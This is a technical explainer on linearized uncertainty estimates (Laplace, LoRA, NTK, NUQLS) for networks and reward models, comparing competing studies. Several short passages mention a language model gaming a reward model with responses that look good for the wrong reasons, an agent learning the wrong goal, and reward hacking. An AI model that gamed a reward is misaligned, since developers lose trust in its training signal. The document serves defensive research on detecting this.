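A last-layer method treats every weight below the final layer as known. For a reward model with 4,096 features and one output, the covariance has about 17 million entries and takes 67 megabytes. The Jacobian is the feature vector, which the network already computes.

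A network with three weights shows what this leaves out. It has two inputs, one hidden unit and a single last-layer weight v, and its output is v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Suppose the trained weights all equal 1, the prior precision and the noise variance are both 1, and all 100 training examples have the input (2, 0). The hidden unit's value is 2 for both that input and the new input (0, 2), so the network outputs 2 for both.

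A last-layer method uses only the hidden value, so it gives the outputs for the familiar and new inputs the same standard deviation, 0.1. But the output for the new input depends on w₂, and the training data contain no information about w₂. The Jacobians with respect to v, w₁ and w₂ are (2, 2, 0) for the familiar input and (2, 0, 2) for the new one. Linearizing in all three weights gives a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar input and 2.45 for the new one.

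The main theoretical argument for including earlier layers is that unfamiliar inputs can end up with familiar final features. How often this happens in large networks is an empirical question.

### The LoRA weights

Low-rank adaptation offers a compromise. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues introduced Laplace-LoRA in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). This method applies the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights after ordinary fine-tuning. They tested it mainly on LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight language model with 7 billion weights. They added rank-8 adapters to two of the matrices in each attention layer and to the output layer, for a total of about 6 million trainable weights.

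The method treats the frozen weights as known. This is easier to defend than treating everything below the last layer as known, because fine-tuning can change only the adapters. The adapters also span the full depth of the network, so an unfamiliar pattern in an early layer can still widen the error bar. However, the error bar leaves out uncertainty remaining from the language model's original training.

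Even for six million weights, a full covariance would have 3.6 × 10¹³ entries and fill 144 terabytes, so Laplace-LoRA also needs to approximate the curvature. Yang and colleagues found that, with such an approximation, the method used only 1–5% more memory than fine-tuning alone. However, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that its memory use at prediction time scales poorly with model size.

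### Approximating the curvature

The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal of H, which has one number per weight. It ignores correlations between weights, which can make error bars far too narrow. Suppose a reward head has one feature for length and another for politeness, and in all 100 training comparisons the longer response scores one unit higher on both features. The comparisons then determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference.

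With a prior precision of 1 and every comparison counted fully, H has diagonal entries of 101 and off-diagonal entries of 100. For a pair in which one response is a unit longer but a unit less polite, the full matrix gives the margin a standard deviation of 1.41, while the diagonal gives 0.14. If a language model learned to write long, rude responses, the diagonal would therefore give an error bar ten times too small. Yang and colleagues found that diagonal curvature did not consistently improve calibration for LoRA weights.

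Kronecker-factored curvature keeps some of the correlations between weights. For each weight matrix, it stores one matrix for how the layer's inputs vary together and another for how the gradients at its outputs do. Multiplying an entry from each gives the approximate curvature for a pair of weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the exact curvature has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while these two matrices have 34 million in total.

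Correlations between layers are still missing. In the three-weight network, v and w₁ belong to different layers, and ignoring their correlation lowers the standard deviation at the new input from 2.45 to 2.00.

LoRA adds a difficulty because one of an adapter matrix's factors can be as large as the weight matrix that LoRA was meant to avoid training. For example, an adapter matrix with 8 rows and 4,096 columns has an 8 × 8 factor and a 4,096 × 4,096 factor. Laplace-LoRA stores a low-rank version of the large factor and builds it up in small steps, so the full factor never has to fit in memory.

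Random projection instead compresses each Jacobian by multiplying it by a random matrix with far fewer columns than there are weights. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) uses this for Jacobians that are too large to store. ActiveDPO, a method for choosing comparisons to label, also uses projected gradients. Projecting a Jacobian down to 4,096 numbers typically changes its squared length by about 2%.

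A projection can preserve lengths closely and still give poor error bars. If the training Jacobians span more than 4,096 directions, the data can determine every direction that remains after projection. An input whose Jacobian was unlike any in the training data before projection may then get a small error bar.

### Sampling by optimization

Another approach avoids the covariance matrix altogether. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, call their version NUQLS. It works as follows:

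1. Train the network as usual to weights w*.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation γ to every weight.
3. Starting from these perturbed weights, run gradient descent on the linearized network until it fits the training data again. The Jacobians stay fixed at their values for w*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new noise to get several sets of weights, often ten.
5. For a new input, compute the linearized output with each set. The spread of these outputs is the error bar.

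Gradient descent on the linearized network changes the weights only in directions that affect its outputs on the training data, so it removes the part of the noise that conflicts with that data and leaves the rest.

In the three-weight network, suppose the noise adds 0.3 to v, 0.1 to w₁ and 0.2 to w₂. The linearized output for the training input rises from 2 to 2.8. Refitting brings it back to 2 by changing the deviations in v and w₁ to 0.1 and −0.1, and leaves the deviation in w₂ at 0.2. The output for the new input is then 2 + 2(0.1) + 2(0.2) = 2.6. Another draw might give 1.4. Over many draws with γ = 1, the standard deviation is 2.45 for the new input and zero for the training input.

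Wilson and colleagues prove that, for squared error and a network with enough weights to fit every training example, the samples follow a Gaussian process with the neural tangent kernel and no label noise. The variance is the earlier kernel formula without the noise term Λ⁻¹ and with γ² in place of 1/λ. Without this term, complete refitting in the reward-head example would give features 1 and 2 a standard deviation of zero, although one has 99 comparisons and the other only three. A developer could not tell from these values which feature needed more labels.

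The factor γ multiplies every standard deviation, so developers can change it without refitting. They usually choose it using validation data. Estimating a standard deviation from only ten samples adds further error, typically about a quarter of its value.

Each refit starts close to a solution, so it needs far fewer passes through the data than training a new network. On a protein regression dataset, NUQLS took 1.4 seconds and a deep ensemble took 1,015 seconds, with nearly the same negative log-likelihood (0.209 and 0.203). On MNIST digit images, NUQLS took 106 seconds and the ensemble took 2,845. Their AUROCs for detecting images from another dataset were 0.930 and 0.932, compared with 0.888 for the trained network without error bars. A variational approximation to the linearized Laplace method took 1,583 seconds and scored 0.889.

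*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) introduces LinearSampling, a software package that implements this procedure and can perturb and refit any chosen subset of the weights. For classifiers, it refits the linearized network to the trained network's own logits using squared error. This avoids cross-entropy, a loss the earlier proof does not cover.

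If the developer samples only the last layer, the error bars depend partly on when refitting stops. A last layer usually has fewer features than there are training examples, so refitting could remove all the noise and leave no spread. In practice, the final features of trained networks are nearly redundant, and gradient descent is very slow to change the weights in directions that barely affect the outputs. If the developer stops early, noise remains in those directions.

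The table compares the storage that these options need for a model with 7 billion weights, 4,096 final features and one output.

| Uncertain weights | Method | Numbers to store | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | Full covariance | 1.7 × 10⁷ | Uncertainty in earlier layers |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Full covariance | 3.6 × 10¹³ | Uncertainty in frozen weights |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Diagonal | 6 × 10⁶ | The same, and all correlations |
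| All | Full covariance | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | Nothing |
| All | Projection to 4,096 numbers | 1.7 × 10⁷ | Directions lost in projection |
| All | Ten samples | 7 × 10¹⁰ | Label noise |

### The case that the last layer is enough

Wilson and colleagues compared linearizing only the last layer with linearizing all the weights, first by analysing the two kernels theoretically and then by using LinearSampling. Their theory uses the Bayes free energy, the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower is better. They analysed randomly initialized networks using random matrix theory, which describes how very large random matrices behave. They took the limit in which the number of training examples and the width of every layer grow in proportion.

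The last-layer kernel and the kernel for all the weights can both reach the lowest possible free energy, about 1.42 per example, when the layers are much wider than the number of examples, the prior precision is well chosen and the noise variance is below 1. When the examples greatly outnumber the width, only the kernel for all the weights can reach it, because the last layer has too few weights to fit all the labels. The last-layer kernel's free energy then grows without limit as the assumed noise approaches zero.

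The theory favours linearizing all the weights only in this regime, but the regime is common. For example, the image classifier ResNet50 has 2,048 final features, and the standard ImageNet dataset has 1.28 million training images, or about 626 per feature.

The theory also assumes that the labels are random numbers unrelated to the inputs. It therefore measures how well each kernel accounts for arbitrary labels, which is only indirectly related to how well it would detect gaps in real data.

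The advantage of full linearization disappeared after training. The researchers trained small networks on Gaussian data and on the outputs of a simple known function, then computed both kernels from the trained weights. The free energy fell for both kernels and ended up lower for the last-layer kernel. They found the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and several small regression datasets.

Part of this reversal follows from the form of the free energy, which has one term for how far the labels are from the predictions and another, the log-determinant, that grows with the variances. Training drives the first term towards zero, so the kernel with smaller variances then scores better, even if those variances are too small. The kernel for all the weights equals the last-layer kernel plus a contribution from earlier layers, so its log-determinant can't be smaller at the same prior precision. Most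 of these tests used a prior precision of 1 for both kernels. The result is therefore weak evidence that the last layer's error bars have the right width.

In experiments on nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection of small benchmarks, linearizing only the last layer gave a better negative log-likelihood on seven datasets, and linearizing the full network gave a better one on two. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.012 for both methods.

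Wilson and colleagues tested eight combinations of network and image dataset. They measured how well the variance of the predicted class's probability separated correct predictions from wrong ones, and from predictions on images from another dataset. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, to classify film reviews from the IMDB dataset as positive or negative. The table gives the AUROCs for the larger tasks, first for all weights and then for the last layer.

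| Task | Detecting errors | Detecting unfamiliar images | Time | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.906 / 0.922 | 0.896 / 0.896 | 7.6 min / 34 s | 22.0 / 10.5 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 0.770 / 0.826 | 0.792 / 0.838 | 7.4 min / 33 s | 22.2 / 10.8 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.813 / 0.811 | 0.796 / 0.773 | 22.0 h / 10.7 h | 66.1 / 14.8 |
| GPT-2, IMDB | 0.842 / 0.823 | Not tested | 2.55 h / 0.26 h | 71.2 / 21.0 |

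The GPT-2 figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.015 for linearizing all weights and 0.025 for linearizing only the last layer. Wilson and colleagues conclude that there is no statistical difference. However, five runs are too few to rule out a useful difference, since the results are also compatible with an advantage of about 0.04 for linearizing all weights.

Wilson and colleagues describe deep ensembles as the strongest method wherever they could run them, although ensembles did not score best on every measure. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.783, below the last layer's 0.826. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble had the best AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, 0.909, but took almost 48 hours. They lacked the compute to run one on ImageNet.

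They interpret the results as a sign that epistemic uncertainty comes much more from how a network uses its features than from the features themselves. If so, cases like the three-weight network, where two very different inputs share the same features, must be rare or unimportant in the tasks they tested.

### The case that last-layer error bars are too narrow

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues take the opposite view. Treating the earlier weights as known removes a source of uncertainty, so with the same prior precision and noise, the last-layer variance can never exceed the variance for all the weights. They try to recover the missing variance without the computation that full linearization requires.

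Write a(x) for the last-layer features and b(x) for the much longer list of derivatives with respect to all earlier weights. The method finds the matrix A that best predicts b(x) from a(x) on the training data, by least squares. It then uses Aa(x) in place of b(x). The resulting variance is

a(x) [G/s² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹]⁻¹ a(x)ᵀ

where G is the sum of a(x)ᵀa(x) over the training examples and s² is the noise variance. The plain last-layer formula has I where this one has (I + AᵀA)⁻¹. The correction therefore amounts to a wider prior on the last-layer weights, and it widens most in the directions where earlier layers contribute most. From this, the researchers prove that the corrected variance is never smaller than the plain one.

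The correction widens the prior, so it matters mainly where data are scarce. If AᵀA is 8 in a direction with no relevant examples, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 3.

The matrix in this formula has only one row per last-layer feature, so predictions take about as much compute as with a plain last layer. Computing A requires one pass over the earlier-layer derivatives. A random subset of the training data is enough for this, and the regression results barely changed when 40% of the data was used.

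In the researchers' experiments, the correction improved on the plain last layer throughout:

- **Regression.** Negative log-likelihood fell on all five UCI datasets, for example from 3.39 to 3.10 on one about the strength of concrete.
- **Exploration.** In a simulated task where an agent must try uncertain actions to find a rare high reward, regret fell by between 51% and 61% at all five difficulty levels. Error bars that are too narrow make the agent stop exploring too soon.
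- **Image classification.** On CIFAR-10, the ECE fell from 0.046 to 0.029. The AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 for detecting photographs of house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 for CIFAR-100 images. Ordinary dropout sampling had a still lower ECE, 0.013.
- **Unfamiliar wines.** For a network trained on red wines, the AUROC for detecting white wines rose from 0.88 to 0.96.

The correction can't recover everything that full linearization would. It computes its substitute for b(x) from a(x), so two inputs with the same final features still get the same error bar. In the three-weight network, it gives the new input a standard deviation of 0.1, just as the plain last layer does. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues bound the difference from full linearization, but the bound depends on how well A predicts the derivatives for a new input, and that prediction is least certain for inputs unlike the training data.

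### Do the two studies conflict?

Wilson and colleagues report that using only the last layer performs as well as using all the weights, while the other study reports that last-layer variances are too small. Both can be right, because most of the first study's measures can't detect error bars that are uniformly too narrow.

Their AUROCs depend only on the order of the variances. Their regression scores and the log-likelihood they report for images also depend on the size of the variances, but before comparing the methods they chose a separate scale for each one on held-out data. This corrects for variances that are all too small by the same factor.

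According to their implementation details, they scaled the error bars to suit the size of an illustrative regression problem with one input, multiplying those from full linearization by √200 and those from the last layer by √2000. The last layer needed a factor about three times larger, which suggests that its unscaled error bars were smaller than those from full linearization.

Experiments on language models also favor linearizing more than the output layer. Yang and colleagues compared Laplace-LoRA on all the adapters with Laplace-LoRA on the output layer's adapter alone. When they set the prior precision from the training data, the expected calibration error (ECE) on a small common-sense dataset was 2.1% with all the adapters and 22.8% with the output layer alone. When they tuned it on validation data, using different training checkpoints, the figures were 7.8% and 11.6%, and each version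 had the lower ECE on three of six datasets. Using all the adapters still gave a slightly better negative log-likelihood on every dataset. Tuning closed most of the ECE gap, as one would expect if the main problem with using only the output layer is that the uncertainty estimates have the wrong width, which validation data can correct.

Width doesn't explain the whole gap, because multiplying all the error bars by a constant keeps their order and so could not raise the AUROC for white wines from 0.88 to 0.96. One possible explanation is that the plain last layer had a poorly chosen prior. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use formulas that fix the prior precision at 1, and for regression they describe tuning only the noise variance. A different prior precision can change the order of the error bars, so tuning it for the plain last layer might have closed some of the gap.

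The other explanation is that earlier layers do help identify unfamiliar inputs. The image results of Wilson and colleagues give this some support. They measured detection of unfamiliar images in two ways on eight tasks, using the variance of the predicted probability and a related measure of disagreement between samples. Full linearization did better in 13 of the 16 comparisons. For detecting errors on familiar images, the last layer did better in 10 of 16. Most differences were small, and the tasks overlap, so these counts are suggestive at best. Both methods also used only ten samples in most tests, and the resulting noise could hide a modest difference in ranking.

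On this evidence, the two studies' results differ less than their titles and abstracts suggest. Error bars from the last layer alone are too narrow before tuning, but they rank familiar inputs about as well as error bars from all the weights. For unfamiliar inputs, both sets of results tend to favor including the earlier layers, though the benefit ranges from negligible to substantial.

### What speaks for each choice

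Linearizing only the last layer suits reward models with a linear head, where a developer can store the exact covariance and update it after every new comparison. It is a reasonable default for abstention and for choosing comparisons to label, if the inputs resemble the training data and there are enough validation labels to set the width of the error bars. It is riskier for discounting doubtful rewards, because a language model in training can produce responses that share the features of good ones for the wrong reasons, and rescaling cannot widen the error bars for those responses alone.

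The subsampled-NTK correction is worth trying when a developer has already chosen to linearize the last layer but has no validation data for sparsely covered inputs. It uses the network's derivatives to set how much to widen the uncertainty estimate, and adds little computation at prediction time. The evidence for it so far comes from small networks and tabular or image data.

LoRA weights are the natural choice for a model fine-tuned with adapters, especially if developers want to set the prior precision from the training data alone. In that setting, including all the adapters made the largest difference. Developers have to approximate the curvature, and Kronecker factors are safer than a diagonal approximation.

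Linearizing every weight has the best theoretical case for anomaly detection, because it can separate inputs that the final features do not. The obstacle is memory. GPT-2 already needed 71 gigabytes, and a model with 7 billion weights is 56 times larger. To test whether the extra memory is justified, a developer can leave one kind of input out of the training data, such as all comparisons of poems, and then compute last-layer error bars for it. If the error bars for poems are no wider than those for familiar text, the final features do not distinguish the two, and the developer needs derivatives from earlier layers.

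## Checking whether the linear approximation holds

Error bars from a linearized network are only useful if that network approximates the real one well. Roughly, this requires the trained network to be nearly linear close to its final weights. That condition is easy to confuse with the claim that a very wide network trains like a linear model from its random starting weights onwards, but the error bars can work even if that claim is false.

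Suppose the one-weight network f = (wx)² starts training at w = 1 and ends at w = 3. For x = 1, the linear approximation around the starting weight is 1 + 2(w − 1). At w = 3 it gives 5, while the network gives 9, so this approximation does not hold throughout training. The linear approximation around the final weight is off by only 0.01 at w = 3.1. If the data determine the weight to within about 0.1, this second approximation holds over the range of plausible weights.

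### The infinite-width result

The neural tangent kernel determines how much training on one example changes the network's output for every other input. The kernel usually changes as the weights do. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the initial kernel approaches a fixed function that does not depend on the random initial weights, and then stays constant during training. A network with a constant kernel trains exactly like its linearization.

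The proof has several conditions:

- The network is fully connected, and its nonlinearity is smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives.
- The initial weights are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of units feeding into it.
- Training follows the gradient continuously, for a period over which the total training signal stays bounded.

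The smoothness condition excludes the popular ReLU function, which has a kink because it replaces negative numbers with zero. Jacot and colleagues suspect that the result holds without this condition. *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019) notes that the proof takes the layer widths to infinity one after another, and that later work extended the result to unlimited training time for squared error.

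Dividing by the square root of the width keeps the kernel constant. For example, a network might have n hidden units and output (1/√n) Σ aᵢwᵢ, with all the weights starting as standard Gaussian draws. If n is 100, the smallest weight change that raises the output by 1 moves a typical weight by about 0.05 and changes the Jacobian by about 5%. If n is 10,000, those figures fall to about 0.005 and 0.5%. In a wide network, many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in the output but barely affect the derivatives. Most software uses a different scaling, and the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) shows that the initial kernel under that scaling grows without limit as the width increases.

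With a constant kernel and squared error, the training error splits into independent patterns. Each pattern shrinks as e^(−κt), where t is training time and κ is the pattern's eigenvalue under the kernel. By t = 3, a pattern with κ = 1 has shrunk to 5% of its original size, while one with κ = 0.01 is still at 97%. Stopping early therefore leaves patterns with small eigenvalues almost unlearned.

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an explanatory post from a training programme for alignment researchers, explains that a network of any width can be linearized. Training the resulting linear model is a form of kernel regression, which predicts from the labels of similar training examples. Width matters only for showing that the original network would behave like the linear model. A commenter on the post objects that hidden units learn useful features in real networks but not in the infinite-width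 limit.

### Kernels of real networks change

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how the kernel changes in image classifiers of ordinary width, mainly on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. It changed quickly during the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data). It then kept changing more slowly for the rest of training, even when they kept the learning rate fixed.

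They also trained networks normally up to some epoch, linearized them there, and trained only the linear model from then on. Waiting three or four epochs before linearizing cut the error rate by at least two thirds compared with linearizing at the start. When they linearized somewhere between epochs 30 and 90, the linear model matched the error rate of a network trained normally for all 200 epochs.

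These results contradict the first claim for ordinary networks but support the second. The support is indirect, because two models can have the same error rate and still give different outputs. Fort and colleagues also used the linear model's test error to decide when to stop training it, so the reported error is slightly too low.

Later studies found that kernels also change when developers fine-tune language models. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that the kernel of BERT-small, a language model, became better aligned with the labels during fine-tuning, and that the learning rate affected the pattern of alignment.

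Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, found that the kernel was more stable in larger models. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, each with about 8 billion weights, to classify the sentiment of financial text. The kernel's size changed, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99, where 1 means the two are proportional.

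The kernels before and after fine-tuning can have a high cosine similarity and still differ in ways that matter for error bars. Suppose a kernel has the values 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and fine-tuning changes the 1 to a 4. The cosine similarity between the two kernels is about 0.9996, but the prior standard deviation in the second direction has doubled. Large kernel values dominate the similarity, while error bars for unfamiliar inputs may depend on small ones. Computing the Jacobians at the final weights is therefore safer, even when the kernel appears stable.

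### Fine-tuning as kernel regression

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has useful features, so it might need only a small, nearly linear change. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class.

Malladi and colleagues first replaced fine-tuning with kernel regression, using the kernel at the pretrained weights. On 12 tasks, this consistently reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. However, kernel regression can succeed even if fine-tuning itself is not linear, so they also checked whether the linear approximation, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel had changed little. Eight tasks consistently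 showed what they call kernel behaviour. They chose the thresholds by hand, and recovering half of the improvement is a lenient standard for a method meant to produce accurate error bars.

The results depended on how the task was presented. A prompt can turn classification into a fill-in-the-blank problem like those the model saw in pretraining, for example by adding "It was" and a blank after a film review. With such prompts and 16 examples per class, kernel regression classified 88.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. For sorting questions by type, where the prompt was only a colon, kernel regression got 56.0% right and fine-tuning 80.3%. With a new output layer instead of a prompt, gaps of about 3 percentage points between the two methods grew to as much as 16. Reward models usually have a new output layer too, so the more favourable results may not apply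 to them.

Later evidence is mixed. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) compared kernel regression with prompt-based fine-tuning on 1 to 1,000 training examples and found a correlation of 0.97 between their test performances. But both methods improve with more data, so their performances would correlate strongly even if their individual predictions differed.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) found that linearizing a model after fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on individual tasks. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), which presents the same experiments on the image model CLIP ViT-B/32, concludes that such models do not naturally fine-tune linearly. Training the linear model directly gave better results than linearizing afterwards. But *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) warns that restricting a model to be linear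 can still hurt performance on individual tasks and doubles the computation needed for training and prediction.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to make fine-tuning more linear by penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and to classify film reviews (SST-2), then compared the result with a linear model. The table shows some of their penalty strengths. KL divergence measures how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ, and is 0 when the probabilities are identical.

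| Task | Penalty | Distance weights moved | Output gap | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

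A penalty of 10 reduced the output gap by 24% on CoLA and 18% on SST-2, with little loss of accuracy. The weakest penalty on SST-2 increased the gap, even though the weights moved less. Without a penalty, the gap on SST-2 was large. For scale, the KL divergence is about 0.54 if one model gives a class a probability of 95% and another gives it 48%.

These fine-tuning studies all linearize at the pretrained weights, so they test whether the network is linear over the distance that fine-tuning covers. Error bars linearize at the final weights, so the network has to be close to linear across the Gaussian around those weights, which can extend much further than fine-tuning moved them. For example, rank-8 adapters on three of RoBERTa-base's 768 by 768 matrices have 36,864 weights. With a prior precision of 1 and little data, a random draw from the Gaussian is typically about 192 units from the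 trained weights, while fine-tuning on SST-2 moved the weights only 2.5 units.

The real network is unlikely to be linear over such distances. Error bars can still be useful, as long as the linear model predicts how the outputs would change if the training data were somewhat different.

### Flat directions and singular learning theory

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem justifies the Laplace approximation for regular models. In a regular model, different weights give different predictions, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best weights. As the amount of data grows, the posterior (the distribution over weights after seeing the data) approaches a Gaussian. Wilson and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to modern neural networks because they often have more weights than training examples.

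Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies models in which many different settings of the weights make the same predictions. The settings that fit the data can form curves or crossing surfaces, which no Gaussian matches. The theory describes the region around a solution by the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε decreases, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^c, where c is the learning coefficient. In a regular model with d weights, c is d/2. In a singular model it can be much smaller, because more of the nearby settings fit the data. AISI asks whether measuring this coefficient during training could predict sudden changes in a model's honesty.

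A network that multiplies two weights, with output vw, shows why the shape of the set of well-fitting weights matters. Suppose a very large dataset shows that the output should be 1, and the prior precision is 1. Training ends near v = w = 1, but every point on the curve vw = 1 fits equally well. The Laplace approximation replaces this curve with a Gaussian stretched along the straight line v + w = 2. That line includes the point v = 2, w = 0, where the real network outputs 0. Averaged over the whole Gaussian, the real network's output is about 0.5 instead of 1.

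Defenders of linearized methods can reply that the prior gives the flat direction a finite variance, so the covariance is well defined. They can add that the linearized network avoids the bad predictions, because it outputs 1 everywhere on the line and its error bar is correctly close to zero. Immer and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, where sampled weights worked far better in the linearized network than in the original.

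Wilson and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a network on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³, with a gap in the middle of the data. The ordinary Laplace approximation overestimated the uncertainty, while the linearized version gave reasonable error bars that contained the true curve.

Linearized estimates can also help with decisions, even if the posterior has the wrong shape. In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) used them to choose which inputs to try when searching for the minimum of a function. On a problem with 784-pixel images, their search found good solutions within a few steps, while a standard Gaussian process did about as badly as random search.

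Kristiadi and colleagues also point out that far from the data, both the prediction and the standard deviation of a ReLU regression network change linearly with the input. A search that maximizes an upper confidence bound may therefore keep choosing more extreme inputs. They suggest limiting the range of inputs and spreading the initial training data across that range.

The defence of linearization also fails at some singular points. Suppose no training example involves the two weights v and w. The penalty on large weights then shrinks both to zero. The derivative of vw with respect to each weight is the other weight, so both derivatives are zero, and so is the linearized error bar, whatever the prior precision. But the data provide no information about these weights, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and vw has a standard deviation of 1. In this case, the linearized network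 leaves out uncertainty about a feature that the real network could have learned but didn't.

### Other solutions that fit the data

A Gaussian around one set of weights also leaves out distant solutions. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies with the data in different orders. Copies made very early in training ended up in separate low-loss regions, or basins, with high error on the straight line between them. Copies made after the first two or three epochs ended up in the same basin, and their predictions differed less.

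*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* discusses an example in which two solutions lead to different behaviour. Researchers trained an agent to play a game in which a coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fit the training data equally well. Error bars around a network that learned one goal may give little sign that the other also fits.

One remedy is to train several networks, compute linearized error bars for each, and combine them. The combined variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the predictions. If two networks predict rewards of 1 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation is 1.12. This method requires as much training as a deep ensemble. It may also help less with fine-tuned language models, since they usually start from the same pretrained weights and may end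 up in the same basin.

### Confidently learning the wrong rule

A reward model can also be confident because it has learned the wrong rule. Suppose people prefer high-quality responses, but in all 99 training comparisons the better response is also one unit longer. The reward head has a feature for length but none for quality. With a prior precision of 1 and full weight for every comparison, the reward difference due to one unit of length has a standard deviation of 0.1. The model might then score a long, rambling answer 0.6 higher than a short, correct one, with two-sigma bounds of 0.4 to 0.8.

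The error bar is narrow because the data determine the weight on length precisely. The calculation assumes that reward depends only on the available features and that the labels are correct.

If the head also has a quality feature on the same scale as length, the standard deviation for this pair rises to 1.41, because the training data don't distinguish the two features. But if the quality feature is only a tenth as large, the standard deviation is 0.22, and a margin of 0.6 still looks reliable. So the alternative feature must be large enough in the Jacobian for the error bar to show that the model may have confused the two.

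Wrong labels are even harder to detect. Reversing every label in the training set of a linear reward head reverses every preference but leaves every error bar the same. This is because the total curvature depends on the features and on p(1 − p), which is unchanged when p and 1 − p are swapped.

Developers can look for wrong rules by writing pairs in which length and quality conflict and asking people to label them. As a related test, AISI suggests training two reward models on separate sets of features and checking whether a sudden divergence between their gradients predicts reward hacking.

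### Tests for a linearized network

A developer can check the linear approximation by drawing weights from the Gaussian and comparing its outputs with the real network's at those weights. A useful measure is the typical gap between the outputs divided by the linear model's standard deviation. For the one-weight network at w = 3, this ratio is about 3% if the weight's standard deviation is 0.1 and 29% if it is 1.

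It also helps to repeat the test with smaller weight changes. Halving them should reduce the gap to about a quarter. If it falls only by half, the code probably computes the Jacobian incorrectly. A large gap with the full-size changes means that the developer should not use the real network with sampled weights, as the CIFAR-10 results showed, but the linearized error bars may still be right. If the real outputs vary much more than the linear ones, the linear model may be missing features, as it does when v and w are both zero.

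**Retrain on a few new examples.** This test comes closest to checking what error bars need. For squared error with unit noise, the linear model predicts that adding an example x with label y changes the output at another input x′ by

[c(x′, x) / (1 + c(x, x))] × (y − f(x)), with c(x′, x) = J(x′) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ

For example, suppose c(x, x) is 0.25, c(x′, x) is 0.1, and the new label is 2 higher than the prediction. Under the linear model, the prediction should then rise by 0.4 at x and by 0.16 at x′. The developer retrains the real network with the new example and compares the actual changes with the expected changes at many inputs. If the actual changes are consistently twice as large, the linear model underestimates how much new data would change the network. Retraining also changes predictions randomly, so the developer should retrain without the new example too and subtract any resulting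 change.

Tailor and colleagues' shortcut for full conformal prediction relies on the same kind of approximation. Its coverage on the protein data was only slightly below the target, which suggests that the approximation was imperfect but useful.

**A developer can check the linearized variances on a small model by comparing them with variances from long-run sampling.** Sampling moves through the space of weights in random steps and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. If both methods use the same prior and loss, and the sampling runs for long enough, any difference between their variances comes from the approximations in the linearized method. The correlation between the two sets of variances shows whether the linearized ones are in the right order, and their ratio shows whether they are too large or too small.

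A deep ensemble is easier to run on larger models than posterior sampling, but it is a less exact reference because its members are not draws from the posterior. Both methods can also miss a wrong rule if they use the same features and labels as the linearized network.

Wilson and colleagues compared prediction scores instead of the variances themselves. The table gives negative log-likelihoods for three regression datasets, where lower is better.

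| Dataset | Linearized Laplace | NUQLS | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −2.48 | −2.40 | −1.65 |
| Kin8nm | −0.78 | −0.80 | −0.91 |
| Protein | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

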